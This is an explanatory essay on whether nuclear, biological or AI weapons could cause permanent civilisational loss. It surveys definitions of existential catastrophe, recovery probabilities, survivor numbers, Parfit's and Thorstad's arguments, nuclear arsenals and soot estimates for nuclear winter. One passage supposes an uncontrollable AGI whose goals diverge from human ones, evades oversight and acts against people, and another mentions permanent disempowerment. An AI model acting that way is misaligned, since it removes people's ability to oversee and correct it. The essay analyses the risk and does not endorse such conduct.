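# Could Nuclear, Biological or AI Weapons Do Damage from Which Civilisation Never Recovers?

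## The three kinds of weapon and the steps from their use to permanent loss

Nuclear, biological and AI weapons could, at worst, affect people all over the world. Any of them might cause a global catastrophe, meaning a disaster that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks its main systems worldwide. An existential catastrophe is worse, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The death toll alone does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. A war might kill billions of people and still leave survivors whose descendants rebuild everything, while an event that killed far fewer might permanently destroy that potential. Whether a weapon could do irreparable damage depends at least as much on what happens over the following decades and centuries as on its immediate effects.

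### What the weapons are

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms or by fusing light ones. One warhead can destroy much of a city through blast, heat and radiation, and states held about 12,500 warheads in 2023. The most credible way for these weapons to cause a global disaster is by cooling the climate, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, cooling the Earth and causing crops to fail far from any target. Researchers call this cooling nuclear winter.

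A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin from one, that people release on purpose. Some agents, such as anthrax, rarely spread from person to person, so an attack harms roughly the people whom the release reaches. Victims of a contagious agent infect others, so the size of the outbreak depends far less on how much of the agent the attacker started with. A pathogen could also destroy crops. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits such weapons, though leading states ran major programmes in the past. ÓhÉigeartaigh also worries that advances in biology keep lowering the cost, skill and equipment that an attack requires, which could in time let small groups acquire weapons of global reach. Few groups would want such weapons, but Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to turn anthrax into a weapon, hoped to kill everyone except its own few thousand members.

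The term "AI weapon" is much less precise than "nuclear weapon" or "biological weapon". Writers use it for at least three different things, and a claim that is true of one is often false of another.

The narrowest is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision for each attack. States have argued for years over how to describe it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, covers any system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts as autonomous if a human sets the parameters of the target beforehand. Sari (2026) quotes another version with the same central test. In September 2026, Italy's Permanent Representation to the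 Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the treaty's 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements of a definition.

The test concerns what the machine does, so it differs from everyday usage. A remotely piloted drone may leave every targeting decision to a person, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, and such a drone falls outside the definition. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI at all. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in some conflict zones, though not yet widely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

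AI can also help people make or use other weapons. A model might help a laboratory design a pathogen or help commanders plan strikes, and faster machine analysis might push a crisis between nuclear powers towards war. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists both military escalation and the speeding-up of fields such as bioscience among the ways AI could lead to global catastrophe. In these cases the pathogen or warhead does the killing, while AI changes how likely the attack is, how many people can carry it out and perhaps how bad it is. Whether anyone can repair the damage still depends on the effects of the germs, soot and fallout.

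An AI system could also act against people itself. Most discussion of this case concerns artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities at or above the human level across the board, which its makers can no longer control. It is a weapon only in a loose sense, since nobody need have aimed it at anyone. In the scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes, the system's goals do not fully match human ones, it evades human oversight because oversight interferes with those goals, and it perhaps alters the Earth's environment on a large scale with no regard for whether people survive. Many research leaders think such an outcome highly unlikely. Unlike a bomb or a germ, the system could still be there afterwards, taking further steps against the people trying to rebuild.

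### From use to permanent loss

The damage would be permanent only if each of several steps led to the next, and each step raises a separate question.

1. Someone uses the weapon, or loses control of an AI system. How likely is that, and on what scale would it happen?
2. The attack and its immediate effects kill people in enormous numbers. How far do the effects spread, and how long do they last?
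3. The systems that keep billions of people alive stop working. Do they fail everywhere, and do they stay down?
4. The survivors are too few to last, or they last and never rebuild industry. Are there enough of them, in places where they can feed themselves? And could they restore industrial technology with the knowledge and materials still within reach?
5. Recovery does not come in time. How long would rebuilding take, and what else might end the attempt first?

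Bostrom (2013) argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent must explain why recovery would not occur. Even a very high death toll does not explain this by itself.

Evidence about one step cannot stand in for evidence about the next. A climate model of nuclear war can estimate how much sunlight the smoke would block and, combined with a crop model, how many people might starve, but not whether the survivors could smelt iron. Research on survival leaves out the earlier steps. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), took several catastrophes as given and asked whether the collapse that followed would lead to extinction within about a generation. She did not address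 how likely the catastrophes were, or whether the survivors might stagnate indefinitely or end up in a dystopia with no way out. Such a study can be combined with work on other steps only if their assumptions match. One of Rodriguez's cases assumes that roads, bridges and power lines are intact, so it cannot be used to describe the aftermath of a nuclear war.

The steps also combine in a way that intuition handles badly. Take the use of the weapon as given. Permanent loss by way of collapse then requires mass death and, after it, collapse, so those two probabilities multiply and every doubtful step shrinks the total. After a collapse the logic turns round. Recovery requires that enough people survive *and* that they rebuild *and* that they do so in time, and failure at any one of these points is enough to make the loss permanent. In symbols:

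P(permanent loss) = P(mass death) × P(collapse) × [1 − P(enough survivors) × P(rebuilding) × P(in time)]

Each probability here assumes that the earlier steps have gone as the chain requires. P(rebuilding), for example, is the chance of rebuilding after a collapse that left enough survivors. If, for illustration, mass death and collapse each have a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25%. If each of the three parts of recovery has a 90% chance of success, the chance of full recovery is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of failure. The overall chance of permanent loss is then 25% × 27%, or roughly 7%. So a person can be confident about each part of recovery and still think that, once a collapse has happened, the chance of permanent loss is more than one in four.

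Each probability also depends on what is assumed to have happened already. A war bad enough to bring down power grids everywhere would also leave less to rebuild with, so an estimate of the chance of rebuilding after a milder disaster would be too hopeful for such a war. ÓhÉigeartaigh makes a related point about disasters that happen together or trigger one another, giving the example that a world damaged by nuclear war might not have the resources to divert an asteroid.

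Some routes to permanent loss have fewer steps. An attack that killed everyone would make the questions of collapse and rebuilding irrelevant. An AI system might also take control for good while cities and power stations kept working. This lasting loss of human influence over the future, called permanent disempowerment, need not involve mass death.

### What counts as collapse

The chain depends on a much stricter meaning of collapse than the everyday one, which covers a failed currency or a fallen government. Rodriguez defines civilisational collapse as an event in which nearly all of the world's critical systems are down at the same time for more than six months. These systems are industrial agriculture, water transport and purification, power production and distribution, transportation, telecommunications and effective governance. A system is down when it produces little or none of its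 usual output.

Each part of that definition narrows what counts as a collapse. A year without telecommunications would not count if farms and waterworks kept running. Neither would the ruin of a single continent, or a worldwide blackout that engineers repaired within a season. Money could lose its value and international trade could stop without a collapse, as long as the other systems kept working. Traditional farming is not on the list, so a village that grows its own food by hand could still feed itself after a collapse.

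The worldwide condition is hard to meet because disasters affect regions unevenly. *No Place to Hide?* compared how different regions would fare under nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several natural hazards. It found that nowhere on Earth is resilient against all of them, but that geographic isolation, food self-sufficiency and good governance help against many, and that Australia is resilient against the widest range. Some region is therefore likely to come through any one disaster better than the rest. It is less clear how long that region could keep its systems running alone, since even Australia depends on trade and cooperation with other countries.

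Researchers disagree about how many deaths would bring about a collapse, most sharply over a disaster such as a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves every building standing. Lewis Dartnell, author of *The Knowledge*, and several academics in a Princeton group on systemic risk think collapse is likely at that level or even below it. Pessimists usually argue that the efficiency of modern supply systems in ordinary times makes them fragile under large shocks, and that these systems depend on one another. One expert told Rodriguez that some specialists expect the economy to fail once 40% or more of people are dead or not working, though she could find no written source for the figure. Rodriguez expects that the four billion survivors would keep critical systems running in at least some places, and most of the experts she spoke to thought it exceedingly unlikely that every system would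 fail everywhere. Both sides are relying on judgement, because the industrial world has never lost half its people.

Collapse could also begin when few people have died and then cause most of the deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the astronomer Martin Rees on the fragility of global supply chains and how quickly cities become uninhabitable once power and food stop arriving.

### How many people would be left

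The table starts from a world population of eight billion. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) puts the population 12,000 years ago at around 4 million. Our World in Data (2025) reports that world population has more than quadrupled over the last hundred years.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Set against earlier populations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | more than twice the world of a century ago |
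| 90% | 800 million | 200 times the world of 12,000 years ago |
| 99% | 80 million | 20 times the world of 12,000 years ago |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | a fifth of the world of 12,000 years ago |

Percentages are misleading for losses this large. A 99% loss would leave roughly as many people as now live in Germany. A 99.99% loss is less than one percentage point higher, but it would leave a hundredth as many survivors, about 800,000. Their prospects would also depend on where they were, since 800,000 people in one farming region would be in a very different position from 800,000 scattered across every continent in bands of a few hundred.

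No disaster of the twentieth century comes near even the mildest of these cases. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, or between 1% and 5% of humanity. Bostrom plotted world population over the last century and remarked that the influenza, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on the graph, where there is perhaps a slight, temporary slowing of growth.

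This is good evidence that the human population can keep growing after tens of millions of deaths, but poor evidence about what would happen after billions. Losing half of humanity would be, as a share of population, about ten times worse than the highest estimate for the 1918 pandemic. Factories, railways and governments also kept working across much of the world through the pandemic and both world wars, so none of those disasters showed how people would act if nearly everything stopped at once. The population curve also measures only the number of people, so it doesn't show the loss of whole communities that the Holocaust destroyed and that never came back.

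The only known population losses of around 90% were regional. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The rest of the world remained intact, and outsiders caused much of what followed in the Americas. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no intact outside world to help or conquer them.

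## What makes a catastrophe existential

Several indigenous nations of the Americas disappeared after Europeans arrived. The loss was final for them, even though humanity kept growing. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom used such cases to distinguish harms that victims can survive from harms that destroy them.

Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A risk is endurable if its victims can recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it. It is terminal if it kills them or permanently and radically reduces their potential to live as they aspire to. A stolen car is endurable for its owner, as a recession is for a country. A life sentence is terminal for the prisoner, and genocide can be terminal for a people. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom wrote that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently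 and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom classed some appalling harms as endurable, including a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He added that both would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. He also thought that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential catastrophe, though it might be terminal for the cities most likely to be hit.

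Bostrom refined the scheme in his 2013 paper. Scope runs from one person up to "pan-generational" harm, which affects all or almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. An existential risk must be both crushing and pan-generational. A famine that killed half of all people, but whose effects faded within the lifetimes of the survivors' grandchildren, would be crushing and global but not existential.

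The 2013 paper also divides existential risks into four classes, which it defines in terms of technological maturity. Bostrom uses this term for a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

| Class | What happens | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | None |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse |
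| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally flawed way that nobody can put right | Unconsummated realisation, ephemeral realisation |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | None |

In an unrecovered collapse, people lose much of today's economic and technological capability and never regain it. Bostrom suggests three things that might prevent recovery: the destruction of some critical resource, the irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool, or a discovery that nobody can erase and that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation. Plateauing means progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level, for example because a stable world regime blocks new technology. In a recurrent collapse, people repeatedly rebuild civilisation and it falls each time, which requires a cause that keeps returning without killing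 everyone.

In one kind of flawed realisation, humanity never puts its mature technology to good use, as when machines without consciousness replace people. In the other, it does so at first, but the resulting state is bound to decay. "Humanity" here means intelligent life that began on Earth, so replacing our species with worthy successors would not count as extinction.

### Ord's definition and looser terms

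In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes three forms by the kind of future that people can no longer escape: a world without humans, a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), and a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

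A catastrophe can be existential without destroying everything. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's explanation that a permanent collapse would count even if some minor kinds of flourishing, or a remote chance of recovery, remained. He leaves the exact threshold vague. An existential catastrophe also need not kill anyone. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far, freezing civilisation in its present state would be enough. Ord dates a slow catastrophe to the point of no return, so a war could be the catastrophe even if people didn't abandon the last city until two centuries later.

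Writers often use "existential risk" for the event as well as for the chance of it. Convergence Analysis cites a paper that puts the chance of a pandemic "causing an existential risk" at one in ten thousand. This wording leaves unclear whether one pandemic in ten thousand would kill everyone or only threaten to.

"Global catastrophic risk" is an even looser term. Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković applied it to anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Other writers require a minimum death toll, such as 10% of the world's population, and most definitions include the Black Death. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, used the term for risks bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, as Beckstead explained in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015). A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity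 but had no lasting effects would meet the 10% threshold but not Open Philanthropy's definition.

### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit famously argued for caring more about whether a loss is permanent than about how many people die. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

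With its unstated premises filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.
2. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so if people do not destroy themselves, almost all of its history may still lie ahead.
3. Losing that history would be a very great loss, even though the people who would live through it do not yet exist.
4. A war that killed everyone would lose all of it.
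5. A war that killed 99% would lose little of it, because the survivors' descendants would recover.
6. The step from 99% to 100% therefore costs far more than the step from peace to 99%.

Some philosophers reject the third premise. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born (summarised in Cremer and Kemp 2024, *Democratising Risk*). On a view like hers, the last 1% of deaths would not outweigh the first 99% in the way Parfit supposed.

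The fifth premise is a factual claim, and Parfit's passage gives no evidence for it. The philosopher David Thorstad states it explicitly when he retells the comparison in *High risk, low reward*, writing that recovery from the 99% war "would take centuries". Beckstead found a general form of this belief among people concerned with the very long-term future, who thought humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, with its prospects much as before. He argued against relying on this belief.

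A little algebra shows how much depends on this premise. Let F be the value of the future that peace would bring. Let r be the share of F that people could still expect after the 99% war, averaged over the ways things might go. If full recovery were certain, r would be 1. If there were an even chance of full recovery and an even chance of nothing, r would be 0.5. Leaving aside the deaths in the war itself:

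Peace compared with the 99% war: F − rF = (1 − r)F

The 99% war compared with extinction: rF − 0 = rF

The deaths are negligible in the calculation because F is so large. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be about 10^16 lives of normal length. Eight billion deaths are less than a millionth of that.

The second difference is larger only if r is above one half. At r = 0.9 it is nine times as large as the first, and Parfit is right. At r = 0.1 the first is nine times as large as the second, because the 99% war has already destroyed nine-tenths of the future and extinction removes only the last tenth. The popular answer would then be correct, though for Parfit's kind of reason, the loss of the future. His comparison assumes that civilisation would survive the loss of 99% of its people, so it cannot be used as evidence that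 it would.

### How long recovery may take

A collapse that looks permanent to the people living through it might be a brief interruption in the history of the species. Whether recovery comes soon enough to count depends on the timeframe. The table uses round figures to compare a 3,000-year recovery with four timeframes.

| Timeframe | Assumed length | A 3,000-year delay as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
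| Living memory | 100 years | 30 times the whole period |
| Recorded civilisation | 5,000 years | 60% |
| The time the species can expect to last | 300,000 years | 1% |
| The time the Earth stays habitable | 1 billion years | 0.0003% |

Living memory matters most to the survivors and their children, some of whom would remember the old world and could describe how it worked. The span of recorded civilisation is a natural measure for rebuilding because people took roughly that long to get from the first states to industry. The figure for the species is a guess based on the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already lived with natural hazards. The last timeframe ends when the brightening sun makes the Earth too hot.

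If industry returned after 3,000 years, about 120 generations would have lived without it. Under Bostrom's definition, the collapse would still not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity's potential would have recovered. He even calls a delay of several million years "brief", since a mature civilisation would need billions of years to gather even 1% of the resources within its reach. But several million years is far longer than our species has existed, and such a delay would be harmless only if people survived it.

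Nobody living fifty years after a collapse of civilisation could know whether it would recover. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, therefore distinguishes between judging an event by the loss it eventually causes and judging it by how it changes the chances of recovery. She leans towards the second. On that view, a collapse that left only a 1% chance of recovery would be an existential catastrophe when it happened, even if civilisation got very lucky and recovered 3,000 years later.

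A stable farming world, in which villages feed themselves for as long as the Earth allows but never rebuild industry, is harder to classify. Bostrom would call this an unrecovered collapse. Greaves says a good definition should also cover a world where far fewer people live at subsistence level and advanced technology never returns. The farming world fits Ord's categories less well. Cremer and Kemp read "civilisational collapse" in his book as a permanent return to life without agriculture, which would exclude farmers, although they might count as people stuck for ever below their potential.

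Counting lives does not settle whether a permanent farming world would be an existential catastrophe. A billion farmers at any one time, for a billion years, would add up to the same 10^16 lives as Bostrom's cautious estimate for the whole human future on Earth. With a hundred million farmers, the total would be a tenth of that. If the world of a billion farmers is an existential catastrophe, the loss must be in how people live or in what only industry makes possible, such as leaving the Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. However, Bostrom argues that the longer the period, the less likely humanity is to stay between bare survival and technological maturity, so over a billion years the farmers would probably either industrialise or die out.

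A third possibility is that factories and power stations return within two centuries, but under a worldwide tyranny. Measuring recovery by industry alone would miss the loss of free institutions. If the regime fell after 500 years, the episode would be endurable in Bostrom's sense. If it never fell, Ord would call it an unrecoverable dystopia. Bostrom would call it plateauing if the rulers blocked new technology, and flawed realisation if they let technology mature. Beckstead worries about a similar sequence, in which an authoritarian regime takes root while the world is weak after a disaster and advanced technology then makes its power permanent.

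### Whether "potential" is too vague

Cremer and Kemp object that these definitions are too ambiguous for rigorous risk assessment. They don't specify how much potential must be lost or how likely the loss must be to last. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about a war and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

Greaves tries to make the word precise. "Potential" might mean the best future that is still possible, but hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. A world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave the best future open, and yet it seems plainly to be an existential catastrophe. Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. That reading fails too, because a permanent tyranny is a disaster precisely when people are not going to act wisely. She concludes that the sensible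 reading is expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. If extinction counts as zero, an event is an existential catastrophe when

expected value before − expected value after > α × expected value before

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose the future is worth 100 before a collapse. Afterwards there is a 30% chance of full recovery and a 70% chance of a permanent farming world worth 10. The expected value falls to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37, a loss of 63. The collapse is therefore existential if the threshold α is a 50% loss, but not if it is 90%. The vagueness of the threshold matters only for cases in the middle. Extinction is existential at either threshold, and a collapse with a 95% chance of full recovery and a 5% chance of the farming world is existential at neither, because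 the loss is only 4.5. Analysts who state their threshold and probabilities can see where they disagree.

They may still disagree about why the farming world is worth 10 and not 80, which is a question of values. Bostrom accepts that his concept is partly evaluative, like "democracy". A black hole is obviously not a democracy, but some borderline cases require a judgement about what democracy is for. He concludes that, because we are uncertain about what is valuable, humanity should keep its options open until it understands more.

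Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot protect their options without first deciding which ones are worth having. Protecting one option may also close off another. For example, extreme surveillance might stop a small group from releasing a deadly pathogen, but it might also help an authoritarian state entrench itself. They accept that almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, and suggest separating the study of how disasters kill people from the question of which futures are good.

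That separation works well for much of the evidence about weapons. Whether a pathogen could reach every island, or whether survivors could smelt iron, does not depend on anyone's view of the good life. Deciding whether the survivors' world has lost most of what mattered is still a value judgement.

### Whether technological maturity is the goal

Under Bostrom's scheme, a world that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology has suffered an existential catastrophe, as has a world that destroys itself in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to group the two, and Bostrom does describe his other classes of existential catastrophe as comparable in seriousness to extinction. Cremer and Kemp trace this grouping to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the hope that technology will carry people beyond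 their biological limits, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, and the belief that effects on the far future should often decide what to do now.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold this combination of views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broad group that includes utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be correct, but they object to a small group using it to define the worst outcomes for everyone.

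Defenders reply that concern about existential catastrophe does not depend on utilitarianism. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who valued humanity's future as a shared project of seeking knowledge, justice and peace, and an existential catastrophe would end or cripple that project. Defenders also reply that Ord's definition does not mention technology. Cremer and Kemp answer that his book still describes humanity's potential largely in terms of expansion into space, so the old goal is still implied.

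The objection is strong against plateauing, where people may be living well. It is weaker against a collapse caused by weapons, which would begin with mass death and probably hunger. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a world of contented farmers can still think it terrible for billions of people to die on the way there. But to count the later centuries as a loss too, they would need a reason beyond the lack of industry.

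### How much future there is to lose

Parfit's billion years are available only if humanity survives to use them. Thorstad shows what happens to the argument if it probably will not. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of existential catastrophe, and every such catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

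v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

That comes to only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a tenth of its level and leave later risks unchanged. The gain is a tenth of v, whatever the level of risk. When risk is higher, a 10% cut removes more danger but protects less future, and the two effects cancel exactly. Thorstad concludes that people who think existential risk is very high cannot use that belief to show that reducing it has astronomical value. Letting the value of each century grow steadily over time raises the gain only modestly. At 20% risk, the same reduction is then worth half the value of the present century.

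The main reply, known as the "time of perils" view, is that humanity is in unusual danger now because its weapons have developed faster than its ability to manage them, but will be much safer if it survives this period. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds 16 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut adds only about a tenth of a century.

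Thorstad doubts that such a sharp fall in risk is coming. He argues that appeals to humanity's growing wisdom lack detail. He takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety. But the danger in that model comes from consumption, whereas most people worried about extinction blame new technology. Safety technology can also create dangers, since a system that could push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting a single capable entity in charge.

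His result reduces how much would be lost through extinction, though extinction would still be irreversible. If humanity's expected future is only four centuries, rather than the ten million centuries in a billion years, the deaths in a war that kills 99% of people are no longer negligible beside the loss of that future. The gap between Parfit's two wars is therefore smaller, and the suffering of people alive today makes up a much larger part of the total harm.

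### Catastrophes that are not existential

A disaster from which humanity recovers can still be among the worst things that could happen, because rebuilding industry later does not help the people who have already starved. Greaves gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which the world returns to normal by 2200. With enough victims, this could be as bad as extinction. It leaves no permanent damage, so one might decide not to call it existential, but that choice of word would not make the torture any less bad.

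It is also hard to predict which disasters people would recover from. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can neatly sort global catastrophes into those that would change humanity's course and those that would not, noting that economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead.

Beckstead guesses that civilisation would be much more likely than not to recover fully from a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people. But he thinks that for nearly every hazard, with advanced AI as the possible exception, such a disaster is far more likely than extinction. If it were twenty times as likely and had a one in twenty chance of doing permanent damage, it would contribute as much to the risk of permanent loss as extinction does.

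## How far the damage from nuclear war would go and how long it would last

A nuclear war would threaten people far from its targets mainly through nuclear winter, the cooling caused by soot from burning cities. Scientists understand some of the steps between the explosions and famine through measurement and well-tested physics, but they have to rely on assumptions for others because nobody has fought a nuclear war against modern cities.

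The broadest recent review of the evidence is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The US Congress ordered the study, and a committee of scientists examined each step from the explosions to their effects on society. The committee ran no models of its own, did not link specific wars to specific outcomes, and left out radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. The climate physics is fairly well understood, and the largest uncertainties are about the fires and how people would respond.

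### Arsenals and treaties

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates the size of the world's nuclear arsenals every year. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) put the total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles for possible use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert. A SIPRI table (2026) gives approximate figures for each country.

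| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by about four-fifths since 1985, when there were around 65,000. SIPRI expects it to start rising again, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster. China's arsenal is growing fastest, but even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will be only about a quarter the size of the Russian or American stockpile.

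For the first time in more than half a century, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). It expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits informally. Washington wants any new agreement to include China, which has refused to take part.

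Negotiators agreed in February that talks should begin soon, but by late October nothing had replaced the treaty, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but a declaration of this kind does not cap the number of weapons.

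### How many weapons would explode, and where

The National Academies proposed four scenarios for researchers to model. The committee counted a target as urban if it was in or next to a population centre of more than 100,000 people.

| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to urban areas | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large war, such as the United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Moderate war, such as the United States and China | 400 | 180 | 220 |
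| Regional war, such as India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 130 |
| Single demonstration shot | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The three larger scenarios assume that states would use about half of their available weapons. An attack would destroy some weapons before launch, defences would stop others, some would fail, and governments would hold some in reserve. Leaders might also escalate in stages and stop before using everything. An Academies study in 1985 made the same assumption and judged it correct to within a factor of two. The 2025 committee warned that the true numbers could be more than double or less than half those in its table.

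These scenarios are guesses about what people would decide, so they can't be checked by measurement. The large scenario includes half of the warheads that New START allowed each side, roughly 1,500 in total, plus 500 shorter-range weapons that the two countries might fire first. With the treaty gone, both countries could put more warheads on the missiles they already have.

The choice of targets may matter as much as the number of warheads, because cities contain so much that can burn. The committee assumed that attackers would mostly aim at missile silos, bases and command centres, most of them outside cities. In its scenario for a regional war, only 20 of 150 warheads explode in or near urban areas. In the best-known earlier study of such a war, by Owen Toon and colleagues in 2007, all 100 bombs hit densely populated urban areas. Neither assumption is obviously right, since a government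 that wanted revenge or had only a few inaccurate missiles might well choose cities.

### How much soot would rise

Toon and colleagues estimated the smoke from the number of people living in the area that burned. They assumed 15-kiloton bombs, each with the explosive energy of 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and took the burned area of 13 square kilometres from Hiroshima. They also assumed about 11 tonnes of burnable material for every person. The reasoning can be written as a product:

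soot aloft = bombs × area burned × people per unit area × fuel per person × share of fuel burned × share that becomes soot × share that escapes the rain

Suppose that 20,000 people live on each square kilometre, all their fuel burns and 2% of it turns into soot. Each bomb then burns 2.9 million tonnes of fuel and produces about 57,000 tonnes of soot, so a hundred bombs produce 5.7 million tonnes. If rain removes a fifth, about 4.6 million tonnes remain, close to the 5 million that many climate simulations of a regional war use. Researchers measure these amounts in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes.

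Each factor is uncertain, and the uncertainties compound because the factors are multiplied together. If only half the fuel burned and half as much of it became soot, the total soot would be a quarter as large. If only 20 bombs hit cities, as in the committee's regional war scenario, the total would fall to about 0.9 Tg, assuming that fires elsewhere added nothing.

Researchers have measured the area burned in Hiroshima, but that was a wooden city in 1945, and modern cities contain different materials and have different fire standards. The National Academies list other unknowns. A blast wave can put out flames, but it can also break open buildings and leave smouldering rubble that later grows into a large fire. Researchers don't know well how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much fuel would go unburned for lack of oxygen. Separate fires may merge into a firestorm, which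 drives a powerful column of hot air upwards, or they may spread slowly with the wind.

How long the smoke lasts depends largely on how high it rises. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but particles can stay for years in the stratosphere, the calm layer above the weather. Soot can also rise higher because it absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which then carries it upward.

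Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory tested this step in 2018 with a computer model of the fire. They simulated a regional war much like Toon's, using fuel data from a US city to represent a generic suburb. Most of the soot stayed below 12 kilometres, roughly the top of the layer where weather occurs. Only 0.20 to 0.24 Tg rose higher, about a twentieth of the 5 Tg usually assumed, and its effect on temperature was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

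Reisner's group also ran a simulation with 5 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, in which the surface cooled by up to 2°C, according to the National Academies. With the same amount of soot, the weapons-laboratory model therefore produced at least as much cooling as the university models. The dispute is mainly about what happens inside the burning city in the first hours.

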